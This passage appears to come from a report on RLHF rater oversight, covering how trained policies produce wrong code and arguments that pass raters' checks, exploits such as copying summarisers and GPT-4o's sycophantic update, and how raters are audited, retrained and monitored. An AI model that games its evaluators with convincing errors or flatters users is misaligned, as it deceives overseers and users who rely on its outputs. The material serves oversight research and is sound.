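The raters who judged programs for Wen and colleagues often began by looking for lines that might fail on unusual input. The trained policy's wrong programs contained fewer of these recognisable mistakes and could pass all of a rater's three to five tests, while the earlier policy's wrong programs typically failed the first one. This is unsurprising, since training had rewarded the policy for passing simple tests.

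The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named blocks that each do one job) and more possible routes through the code. Raters who can't follow a program's logic have to rely more on their tests, and these programs often passed simple tests. The program length limit that Chandna and colleagues criticised may account for some of the dense code, but raters face the same difficulty whatever the cause.

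Wen and colleagues compare two wrong programs meant to read a list of numbers and answer queries about parts of it. The earlier policy's program computes each answer in a short function called "check", which returns 1 if the numbers at both ends of the queried part are 0, and returns 0 if their sum is 0 otherwise. For most other pairs it returns nothing, so Python prints "None". A rater can expose this by testing the list 1, 1 with a query covering both numbers, or can see from reading the function that some cases are missing.

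The trained policy's program used nested loops and conditions without a helper function. The rater put more effort into testing it, but it passed every test the rater tried and its errors were missed. It passed only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program, whose readability had helped the rater catch its errors.

The rater's tests could also reveal very little. If the rater had written three tests, each as demanding as one drawn at random from the full set, the trained policy's program would have had about a 0.268³, or 2%, chance of passing all three. Writing more easy tests would not have helped much. A better check for problems like this is to write a slow but obvious solution, generate many small random inputs and compare the two programs' outputs. A good programmer might need five to ten minutes for this, and raters had only ten. The check also fails if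 the rater has misunderstood the problem, because the obvious solution will contain the same mistake.

Random testing works better alongside a targeted test based on something the program seems to assume. In another problem, people queue for 25-rouble cinema tickets with notes of 25, 50 or 100 roubles. The clerk starts with no money, and the program must decide whether everyone can get change. A correct program can count the notes in the till. The earlier policy's program checked the one or two notes before the current one, and the rater saw that this could fail at the start of the queue.

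Wen and colleagues say the code would cause an out-of-bounds error. In Python, though, position −1 in a list means the last item, so the code usually gives a wrong answer instead of crashing. Given the queue 50, 25, the program takes the first customer's change from the second customer and outputs yes.

The trained policy's program avoided this mistake and passed all five of the rater's tests. But when someone paid with a 100-rouble note, the program still looked at the notes immediately before that one in the queue. A good test would put the necessary change further back, as in 25, 25, 25, 25, 50, 50, 100. The clerk can serve everyone in this queue, even though the two notes before the 100 are both 50s. Once a rater has noticed the program's assumption, writing and running such a test takes a minute or two.

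Random inputs are unlikely to expose some security errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that should open files only inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT wrote a solution that checked the path with "startswith", which tests whether one piece of text begins with another. The function passes the obvious tests: it accepts /safedir/notes.txt and rejects /etc/passwd. But it also accepts /safedir_old/notes.txt, which is in a different folder, because that path begins with "/safedir" too. A rater who tries that path will see the error.

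CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find errors in code, flagged this problem and suggested a Python function called "commonpath", which compares paths folder by folder. It also flagged symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to another location. "Commonpath" alone doesn't solve the second problem, because a link inside /safedir has an acceptable path wherever it points. The program must first find out where the link leads. To test this, the rater can put a link to an outside file in /safedir and ask the function to open it. Both tests are quick, but raters have to know to run them, so training could help by giving raters a list of common pitfalls for each kind of task.

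Thorough code review can take far longer than raters usually get. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. They sometimes didn't know a particular library well enough, and extra time doesn't always fix that. The snippets were usually short, and the researchers did not study errors spread across many lines. Checks that work on a single function may be much less useful for a change that involves a dozen files.

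### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

A contradiction is one of the easiest faults to notice in an argument. In one example from Wen and colleagues, the policy before RLHF explained in detail why answer A was correct and then gave evidence for B. The rater objected that the argument supported both. After RLHF, the policy tended to defend a single answer throughout, even when that answer was wrong. Raters lost a useful warning sign, although the answers were no more accurate.

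A subtler example comes from a question about how hybrid open-access journals differ from full ones. The right answer was that hybrid journals have both free and paid content. The policy chose the other option, that hybrid journals use "green" open access while full ones use "gold". Green normally means that authors put a copy in a public archive, and gold means that the journal makes the article free. The policy argued that hybrid journals use green because they let authors pay to make an article free, then gave the same reason for saying that full journals use gold, and the rater found the logic reasonable.

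To find the fault, a rater can write out the argument as a series of short steps and look for the one on which the conclusion depends. Here it is the step from "authors pay" to "green". The policy draws opposite conclusions from the same fact, so that fact can't establish the difference between the two kinds of journal. The argument would sound just as good with "hybrid" and "full" swapped. Writing out the steps of a short argument and checking them might take two or three minutes. This method is less helpful if every step is valid but the first premise is false, because the rater then has to go back to the source.

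Another check is to answer the question before reading the argument. A policy's argument for one option directs the rater's attention to the evidence for that option. A rater who already has a tentative answer can compare the two positions and look into why they differ. This takes about as long as answering the question unaided, which is too slow when the source is long. In the reading task, three minutes was often not enough to find an independent answer. A faster alternative is to read the question and the options first, then search the source for evidence for the option that the policy rejected. Neither method helps much if the policy's argument rests on a misconception that the rater shares.

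Raters need a different check for answers that are long or confident in tone. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive text, and experiments reviewed by Ryser and colleagues suggest that people trust fluent, well-structured answers whether or not they are true. A rater can list an answer's claims in plain words, leaving out phrases such as "clearly establishes", and mark the ones that the conclusion needs. In a long answer, many true claims may turn out to be irrelevant. The list removes the effect of style, but the rater still has to find out which claims are true, and listing the claims in a long answer could take several minutes.

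Raters also need to know what to do when they find a bad step, because a flawed argument can end in a correct answer. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) collected model responses to questions about images, including maths problems and exam questions from 30 subjects. Experts examined responses that had reached the correct final answer, and the researchers discarded 40% of these for flawed reasoning. If the task is to judge only the final answer, as it was for Wen and colleagues, rejecting every response with a bad step would exclude many correct answers, so a bad step is a reason to return to the question. If the instructions also require sound reasoning, a bad step may be reason enough to reject the response.

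The same project shows how instructions can make such judgements more consistent. Three experts judged each item, but in early trials they often disagreed. Some marked doubtful points as errors, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture was unclear. Yasunaga and colleagues then told the experts to concentrate on major errors and omissions. Major errors included serious misreadings of the image, clear flaws in reasoning and clear factual mistakes. Including omissions matters because a vague answer may contain nothing false. The caption "this is a photo of a person" is accurate but useless if the task was to describe the picture in detail.

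With the new instructions, all three experts agreed on whether a response was correct in 75% of cases, up from 61%. If each expert independently reached the usual verdict with the same probability on every item, that probability would have risen from about 85% to 91%. Agreement on which of two responses was better also rose, from 63% to 75%. Agreement improved even though the published instructions mistakenly describe a "reasoning error" as a response that fully addresses the question with accurate reasoning.

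Greater agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. Raters told to ignore minor faults may all ignore the same important one, especially if it takes up only half a sentence. The false step in the argument about hybrid journals is that short, but the conclusion depends on it. Instructions could reduce this risk by defining a major error as one that would change the verdict if corrected. Yasunaga and colleagues don't report whether their experts' verdicts became more accurate, so the higher agreement may partly reflect a shared habit of letting small errors pass.

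## How raters are retrained after an exploit is found

A better check improves training only if raters adopt it and the reward model is trained on their corrected judgements. Retraining starts when someone discovers an exploit, meaning a feature that wins approval without the quality raters are supposed to reward. The developer then collects and sorts examples, changes the guidelines, and has raters practise, take a test and return to work under monitoring. Labels affected by the exploit need redoing before the developer retrains the reward model. Two OpenAI summarisation projects, a year apart, come close to a documented case of this process.

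### A summariser that copied

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The reward came from raters, who picked the best of four summaries 60,000 times. Their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. The trained policy copied whole sentences 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts. A baseline that took the first three sentences beat the policy on 60% of the articles and 55% of the posts.

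Copying does keep a summary truthful. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries and 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from this policy to be accurate, compared with 19 and 8 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But they didn't think accuracy explained why raters preferred copied text to the human-written summaries. They suspected that some raters checked mainly for copying because it was quick, but they didn't measure how many.

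In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to fix the mismatch between what researchers wanted and what raters rewarded. They gave raters detailed instructions and paid practice, answered questions in a shared chat room, and tracked how often raters agreed with researchers.

Agreement between raters and researchers improved, though the raw figures aren't comparable. In the first project, a researcher and a rater picked the same Reddit summary out of four 38% of the time, and two researchers did so 61% of the time. (These figures are from the appendix. The main text gives 46% for researchers and raters, but the appendix lists 46% as the agreement between pairs of raters.) In the second project, raters chose between two summaries and agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

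Guessing would produce 25% agreement in the first project and 50% in the second. A rough correction is to subtract the chance rate, then divide by the difference between 100% and the chance rate. After this correction, agreement between researchers is 48% in the first project and 46% in the second, so the two tasks look about equally hard. Agreement between raters and researchers rises from 17% (or 28%, using the main text's figure) to 54%. However, the 54% is based on the uncorrected 77%, which comes from comparisons of summaries by a single model. The estimate for the whole training set was 73%, or 46% after the correction. The second project also recruited from more places and dismissed its weakest raters, so the improvement can't all be due to training.

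The raters' standards may also have changed. In the first project, they preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to a human-written summary 97% of the time. In the second, simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts. This comparison is only suggestive because the second project selected its posts and summaries differently. On news articles, raters still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked. Some of what had looked like a shortcut may have been a reasonable response to poor human-written summaries.

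### Finding and sorting the errors

In an audit, careful judges re-examine a random sample of the outputs that raters approved, with no time limit. The sample has to be large enough to include the exploit. If a fault appears in 2% of approved outputs, an audit of 100 has a 13% chance of missing it. The judges also need a sample of rejected outputs, since approved ones alone don't give the false positive rate.

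An audit can also find a problem without anyone acting on it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

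Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, then began withdrawing it on April 28.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, OpenAI promised to change its training techniques and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). It later committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good, adding evaluations for sycophancy, and giving more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early test phase for some releases.

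The list doesn't include new guidelines for paid raters, perhaps because the suspect approvals came from ordinary users, whom a company can't train. It can only give their approval less weight or balance it with other signals. An audit should therefore establish whose judgements rewarded the fault before the company retrains anyone.

Auditors then have to sort the examples. Sorting them by the check that would have exposed the error is more useful for training than sorting by subject. An invented quotation in a history answer and an invented statistic in a medical one belong together, because looking for the source would catch both. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking people to describe what is wrong with an output instead of ranking it. Two judges who disagree about which fault matters most may still accept that the other has found a real one. Auditors could also use these descriptions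 to sort the examples.

### Rewriting the guidelines

Raters need guidelines that tell them how to apply a principle. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic told its raters that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. It didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. A guideline such as "open every link that supports the main claim" would have been easier to follow, though it would have made each rating slower.

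Guidelines can also prioritize the wrong quality. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, raters prioritized helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A persuasive error can seem very helpful, so a rater who notices a doubtful claim may still follow the training guidelines and prefer the answer that contains it. More practice at spotting errors won't fix this problem with the guidelines.

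Asking about each quality separately can reduce such conflicts. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters who gave a single overall preference agreed with each other 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Stiennon and colleagues likewise had raters score the accuracy of finished summaries separately from coverage and readability. A summary with even a small claim that wasn't in the original post could score at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy.

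Vague categories also cause disagreement. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset for training models to avoid harmful answers, reports that its researchers and raters disagreed about what made an answer harmless, including how much its correctness should count. The researchers blamed overly simple criteria. They moved to a group of 70 full-time raters, discussed the raters' questions almost daily for a time, and required at least 90% agreement on inspected batches. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%, which shows greater consistency but not necessarily greater accuracy.

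*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that a rater's role determines who should give way when the rater disputes a guideline or a gold label. If raters extend the designers' judgements to new cases, the designers can overrule them freely. If raters provide evidence about a fact, the designers have reason to take a disagreement seriously. If raters represent the public, they have some authority of their own, and uniform answers may not be desirable. Whether a program works or a citation exists is a question of fact, so raters should be able to challenge a gold label during training. Otherwise, they may learn the auditor's mistakes along with the new check.

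### Practising on explained examples

New raters in Stiennon and colleagues' project first labelled a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers moved on. A speed requirement keeps costs down, but it also favours the kind of shortcut that may have caused the copying problem. A test of a slow check should therefore allow enough time to do it.

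The explanations matter because raters can learn to recognize the examples without learning how to do the check. Suppose every practice item with a fabricated source also contains a precise statistic. A rater could pass the test by rejecting answers with precise statistics, without opening any sources. That rater would then reject good answers that quote real figures and approve invented quotations without numbers.

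A better test includes items that have the same fault as the practice examples but look different, along with correct items that closely resemble those examples. For citations, raters could practise on invented journal articles, then be tested on a real report that doesn't support the claim, mixed with real articles that do. Raters could also name the faulty passage and explain how they checked it, which makes a lucky rejection easier to spot. Agreement with researchers on practice items doesn't show whether this kind of training improves detection on new outputs.

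Developers can also build a check into the task so that raters don't have to remember to do it. Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down what they understood from each summary before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities that raters might have missed if they had read the post first, because they would already have known what the summary was supposed to mean. The extra step takes time on every item, though on many items it reveals no problem.

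### Monitoring with seeded items

After training, a developer can see whether raters keep applying the check by placing seeded items, which are tasks with known answers, unannounced among their ordinary work. Scale AI, which supplied raters for Ziegler and colleagues, built its seeded items from cases where several trusted raters agreed. It adjusted how often each rater received them based on its confidence in that rater, and removed raters who did badly.

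The seeded items came from the policy before training. They looked like the ordinary tasks at first, but as training changed the policy's style, raters could in principle tell the two apart. A rater could then be careful on the seeded items and hurry through the rest. Seeded items therefore need to be replaced regularly with outputs from the current policy, and each new one needs a gold label. If only cases where trusted raters agree are used, a persuasive error that fools all of them becomes a seeded item with the wrong label.

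Estimates of a rater's false positive rate are imprecise when they rest on few seeded items. If the actual rate is p, an estimate based on n wrong items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At a rate of 30%, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points with 50 wrong items and about 3.2 with 200. A 95% range extends about two standard errors each way, so a rater who approves 15 of 50 wrong items could plausibly have an actual rate between 17% and 43%.

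Measuring an improvement takes even more items, because the measured rates before and after training are both uncertain. Suppose training lowers the true rate from 30% to 20%. With 50 wrong items each time, the difference has a standard error of 8.6 points, nearly as large as the 10-point improvement. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level would require about 290 wrong items before training and another 290 after.

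Monitoring should also include correct items, to show whether raters have become better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones or only more suspicious. In the earlier example, a course that improved discernment would have raised d′ from 1.81 to 2.32. With 50 correct and 50 incorrect items both before and after the course, that gain of 0.51 has a standard error of about 0.45, so it could easily be due to chance. With 200 of each, the standard error falls to about 0.22.

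These numbers can take months to collect for one rater. Suppose that one task in 20 is a seeded item, half of the seeded items are wrong, and each task takes ten minutes. A rater then needs 2,000 tasks, or more than eight weeks of full-time work, to judge 50 wrong seeded items. A group of 40 raters would judge 200 wrong seeded items in about 33 hours of work each. Seeded items can therefore be used to detect a change in a group within a week, but identifying one weak rater takes much longer. The group should also see many different items, because one unusually hard item would otherwise distort everyone's results.

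### Redoing old labels and retraining the reward model

Labels collected before raters are retrained still reward the exploit. Ziegler and colleagues had a related problem. They collected labels continuously while the policy trained, so some of a poor rater's labels might already have reached the reward model by the time the system identified that rater. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead, as Stiennon and colleagues did, so that a developer can finish checking the labels before training on them.

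Adding new labels to the old ones may not be enough to correct the reward model. In the first section's example, only 40% of raters preferred a right answer to a wrong one with an invented citation. Suppose that 80% prefer the right answer after retraining, and that new labels make up a fifth of all labels on such pairs. The combined share preferring the right answer is then 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80%, or 48%, so the reward model would still score the wrong answer slightly higher. New labels must make up more than a quarter of the total for the right answer to score higher.

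That mixture is plausible. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic updated its policies about weekly for five weeks and retrained its reward models on a mix of new and existing comparisons. The new data made up 22,000 of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, or 19%. Keeping the old labels made sense there because Anthropic was trying to improve the reward model's judgement of high-scoring answers, not to correct a known exploit.

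Discarding all the old labels can also hurt the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that attempts to filter their data generally made the reward model less accurate. Raters' less confident labels were still worth including, and leaving out raters who agreed less with others didn't help. But if accuracy means predicting raters' choices, a label that repeats a common mistake can improve the score, so this result is weaker evidence for keeping labels when raters share a mistake.

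A compromise is to have retrained raters rejudge old comparisons that contain the exploited feature. They should redo all such comparisons, or a random sample, not only the ones that look wrong. For example, if the new labels cover only fake citations, the reward model may learn to penalise citations in general. The reward model also needs access to the source to tell fake citations from real ones, and the reward models in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues lacked that access.

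During the project, the InstructGPT team revised its instructions to raters and the questions it asked them. For example, it dropped a question about whether an output was potentially harmful because raters had to speculate too much about how someone would use the output. Labels collected under different instructions may be answers to different questions, so developers need to record which version of the guidelines each rater followed.

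### Retraining raters or replacing them

A developer can choose different raters instead of retraining the ones it has. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI screened candidates on how often they agreed with researchers about sensitive content and how to rank answers, how well they wrote answers to sensitive requests, and which groups' sensitivities they felt able to recognise. It aimed for at least 75% on both kinds of agreement, though this wasn't a strict cutoff, and ended up with about 40 raters.

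The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while unscreened raters from the same suppliers agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore didn't produce higher agreement, but it focused on sensitive content and wasn't designed to find people who catch factual errors. The team also trained reward models on labels from some groups of raters and tested them on others. The models predicted the choices of unfamiliar raters with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels had trained them. If groups of raters are this similar, replacing one with another from the same suppliers probably won't remove a mistake they share.

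Anthropic, by contrast, selected raters partly by spot-checking how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, and didn't filter them by agreement. It hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less careful checking. Its researchers later compared labels and agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time. Its largest reward model matched the researchers' labels slightly more often than the raters did, which would make sense if individual mistakes partly cancelled out.

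The reward models could still be badly wrong. In one test, they strongly preferred a confident but false answer about American presidential elections to a better one that admitted ignorance. The false answer claimed that there were 270 electors and that a candidate needed 250 votes, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer, so it differed from the model outputs in the training data, but it is the kind of answer that a rater who doesn't check facts might approve.

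Hiring experts improves rater ability more than retraining does, but it is expensive. Yasunaga and colleagues offered $250 an hour to experts in mathematics, general topics and each of 30 academic subjects. At ten minutes per verdict, each verdict would cost about $42, and 10,000 would cost more than $400,000 with only one expert per item. Their benchmark needed only a few thousand careful labels, but training a reward model can take tens of thousands of comparisons or more, and new ones are needed as the policy changes.

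Whether to retrain raters or use experts should depend on why the raters missed the error. If they never opened the links, retraining is cheaper, and experts given the same vague instructions might not open them either. If they couldn't follow a proof or didn't know a programming library, a short course is unlikely to help, and the task should go to someone with that knowledge. New experts still need practice with the guidelines and their own seeded items. Sending them only the difficult items would limit the cost, provided that raters can recognise what is beyond them and are allowed to pass it on without losing pay.

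### Fatigue and inconsistency

A rater who has learned the check may still stop using it late in a shift. Suppose the false positive rate is 30% for the first six hours and 40% for the last two. The average for the day is 32.5%, and even with 200 wrong seeded items, the developer couldn't reliably distinguish that from 30%. The developer would have to spread seeded items across the day and compare the false positive rates at different hours.

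There is little direct evidence about fatigue among people who rate model outputs. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that sustained strain could shift what raters prefer and describe how to test this, but they report no measurements. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content. A shared workload would be the greater concern because it could push all raters toward the same quick judgement while they continued to agree with each other. Replacing tired raters with experts would not remove this cause if the experts had the same workload.

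Raters' standards can also drift. When Ziegler and colleagues tried having raters score summaries from 1 to 10, the scores shifted as raters got used to the changing policy. Stiennon and colleagues guarded against drift by including comparisons between one fixed model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. The share of raters preferring each stayed roughly constant.

To check whether individual raters are consistent, a developer can repeat an item weeks later or reword it slightly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often give answers without a stable opinion, especially on questions of value. Using existing datasets, they found that excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Choosing which raters to remove can therefore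 change what the reward model learns, even when the guidelines stay the same.

Ghafouri and colleagues expect judgements to be more stable when one answer is clearly better, so inconsistency may be a smaller problem for plain factual errors than for harm. Persuasive errors are less clear-cut, since a rater may find a citation convincing one week and open it to check the next. Repeating items would reveal this inconsistency, but it would not identify a rater who never opens the citation and gives the same wrong verdict every time, so a developer also needs seeded items with gold labels.

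## Whether training improves detection

No published experiment appears to have trained RLHF raters on failure patterns and then measured their false positive rate on new outputs from a trained policy. The evidence for training raters therefore comes from other tasks, such as students solving puzzles with ChatGPT's help or people learning where an image classifier goes wrong.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) had two groups of raters judge the same 209 pairs of answers, mostly of the kind that preference training uses. One group was highly educated staff with several rounds of annotation training, and the other came from the general public. They gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. The study didn't compare either group's verdicts with gold labels, so it doesn't show whether the trained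 raters were more accurate. The groups also differed in education, so any difference between them couldn't be attributed to training alone.

For *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), 14 faculty members and graduate students practised before marking errors in model responses, spending about six minutes on each response. In a check on 210 responses, three annotators averaged an F1 score of 95.7 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of objections that are right.) Careful academics can evidently do very well on tasks with clear answers, but the project had no untrained group, so we don't know how much the practice helped.

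### Warnings and short lessons

The simplest training is to tell people that models make mistakes. Puppart and Aru (2025) tested this in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, with 36 students in their last year of school in Estonia. One group spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of hallucinations. The control group read only a general introduction. Every student then received eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of them wrong, and chose whether to use each answer.

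Students who read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Calculated from the group averages, d′ was about 0.37 for the students who read the full text and 0.73 for the control group. This gives no sign that the lesson improved discernment, though there were too few students to prove that it did harm.

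Many of the rejections seem to have come from doubt rather than from working out the right answer. Students who rejected a wrong answer then chose from four others, and they picked the right one 32% of the time, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Taking longer didn't clearly help, because slower students accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones.

Puppart and Aru excluded five students who had read the lesson in under 30 seconds, which removed careless readers from only one group. If anything, this should have made the lesson look more effective.

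Other short lessons have done better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people accepted an AI's wrong advice less often after being warned that it did worse on unfamiliar data. They also cite Morrill and Noetel, whose five-minute text made readers less likely both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice, as would be expected if readers had become better at telling the two apart. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments, but their sample is too small to settle the disagreement.

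Encouraging distrust can also backfire. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with advice from an AI that became less accurate during the experiment. According to TRR 318, the German research centre behind the study, urging participants to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

These results make sense if a general warning mainly changes how readily raters reject an answer, since they learn from it that some outputs are wrong but not which ones. The Bad News Game had a similar effect on people judging tweets.

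### Practising how to question an answer

A longer course can include practice. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 116 students aged about 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop two days before the test. In the workshop, they learned why language models give incomplete or incorrect answers and discussed faulty outputs as a class. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

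In the test, students solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out information the model needed, and nobody told the students this.

| | Workshop | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
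| Final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop seems to have made students more willing to challenge a poor prompt, while the small difference for complete prompts could be due to chance. Their judgements of whether the chatbot had answered correctly also depended more on whether the prompt was complete.

It is less clear that the students became better at telling good prompts from bad ones. Clerc and colleagues found a d′ of 0.53 in the workshop group and 0.28 in the control group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.15). These measurements are crude because each student saw only three prompts of each kind. The researchers suggest that the workshop may mostly have helped students act when they noticed a problem. That would still be useful for raters, who miss some persuasive errors because they don't open the source.

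Knowing how to act also seems to matter. Control students gave worse final answers when they replaced a complete prompt with their own than when they accepted it. Workshop students could rewrite complete prompts without this loss. Similarly, a rater who learns only to object might change a good answer into a bad one.

The experiment has several limits. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed in science ability. They also excluded 27 workshop students who missed the test. For privacy, they kept no transcripts, so they could compare a student's verdict with the quality of the prompt but not with the correctness of the answer the student saw. The results therefore don't include a false positive rate. The workshop didn't cover checking facts against outside sources, the main skill raters need for citations.

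Students' questionnaire answers about their attitudes to AI and their thinking habits didn't reliably predict how they behaved in the test. In Puppart and Aru's study, students who read the full lesson felt better informed about using ChatGPT wisely, even though they rejected more of its right answers. Asking raters whether a course helped is therefore not a reliable way for a developer to judge it.

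### What experience teaches

Raters judge hundreds of outputs, so they might learn to spot errors without being trained. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments (with hypotheses and analysis plans recorded in advance) on how people respond to repeated good or bad advice.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.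 Depending on the experiment and group, participants either learned the right answer after every conversation or never did.

The table gives the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback on the truth | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: language model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
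| 2: language model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: language model | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: language model | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The fifth question differed between experiments. The first two, with 123 and 128 students, used a question the participant felt unsure about, which helps explain the very high rates. The adviser was right about half the time. The third experiment, with 420 students, used the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the adviser was always wrong and everyone who switched made a mistake. The fourth used questions people had answered confidently, whether rightly or wrongly, and the adviser was again right about half the time.

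The third experiment gives the clearest comparison because Jones and colleagues chose at random which participants received feedback. With feedback, 67% of participants followed an adviser that had always been right, and 21% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, 38% followed the adviser that had always been right and 48% followed the one that had always been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

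Feedback clearly helped people resist the bad adviser, but it seems to have made them easier for the good adviser to mislead. When the good adviser made its first mistake after four successes, 67% of people who had been told about those successes gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of, compared with 38% of people who had not been told. Feedback had taught people how much to trust the adviser, but this didn't help them when it was wrong.

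Training can teach raters to distrust a source without teaching them to find its errors. Distrust works well if the source is always wrong, because people can reject everything it recommends. But a model is right about some questions and wrong about others, so a more distrustful rater rejects more correct outputs along with the incorrect ones. To help raters tell the two apart, feedback has to direct their attention to something that distinguishes them. The feedback in these experiments gave only the correct answer. Participants had to work out for themselves which step of the adviser's argument had failed, and they had no particular reason to try.

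Without feedback, participants learned even less, though they still noticed some errors. When the adviser disagreed with them in the third experiment's first four conversations without feedback, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. Yet resisting several false claims didn't make them more sceptical in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

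An error that raters miss looks to them like a correct answer. If a policy's errors become more persuasive, raters find fewer of them and may conclude that the policy has improved, so more experience could make raters more trusting.

Participants in the fourth experiment also trusted the language model from the start, siding with it in 83% of their first disagreements, before it had any track record. Discovering errors doesn't always reduce such trust. Among the ChatGPT users whom Ryser and colleagues surveyed, 49% said that hallucinations hadn't changed their trust, while 31% reported a significant loss. After seeing an example of a hallucination in the survey, one participant felt insecure about every answer an AI had ever given. Suspicion of every answer doesn't help people decide which ones to reject.

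Jones and colleagues' results offer some support for having raters answer a question before they read the policy's argument. Combining the experiments, they estimated that true claims were only about 1 percentage point more persuasive than false ones for people who were 50% confident in their own answer. At 90% confidence, the gap was about 17 points, mainly because people who were confidently right were harder to mislead. But confidence helps only when it is justified, and 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

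Participants' self-rated expertise didn't predict resistance to persuasion, although only 3% of the ratings were "advanced". People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but this is a correlation, so it doesn't show that training people to think harder would have the same effect.

The setting also differed from a rater's job. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, couldn't look anything up, and had only five short conversations rather than months of work. The model they argued with was instructed to mislead them when its assigned answer was false. The experiments are good evidence that exposure alone may teach very little, but they didn't test a course that explains each error and gives raters a way to check for it.

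### Teaching a standard or a map of weak spots

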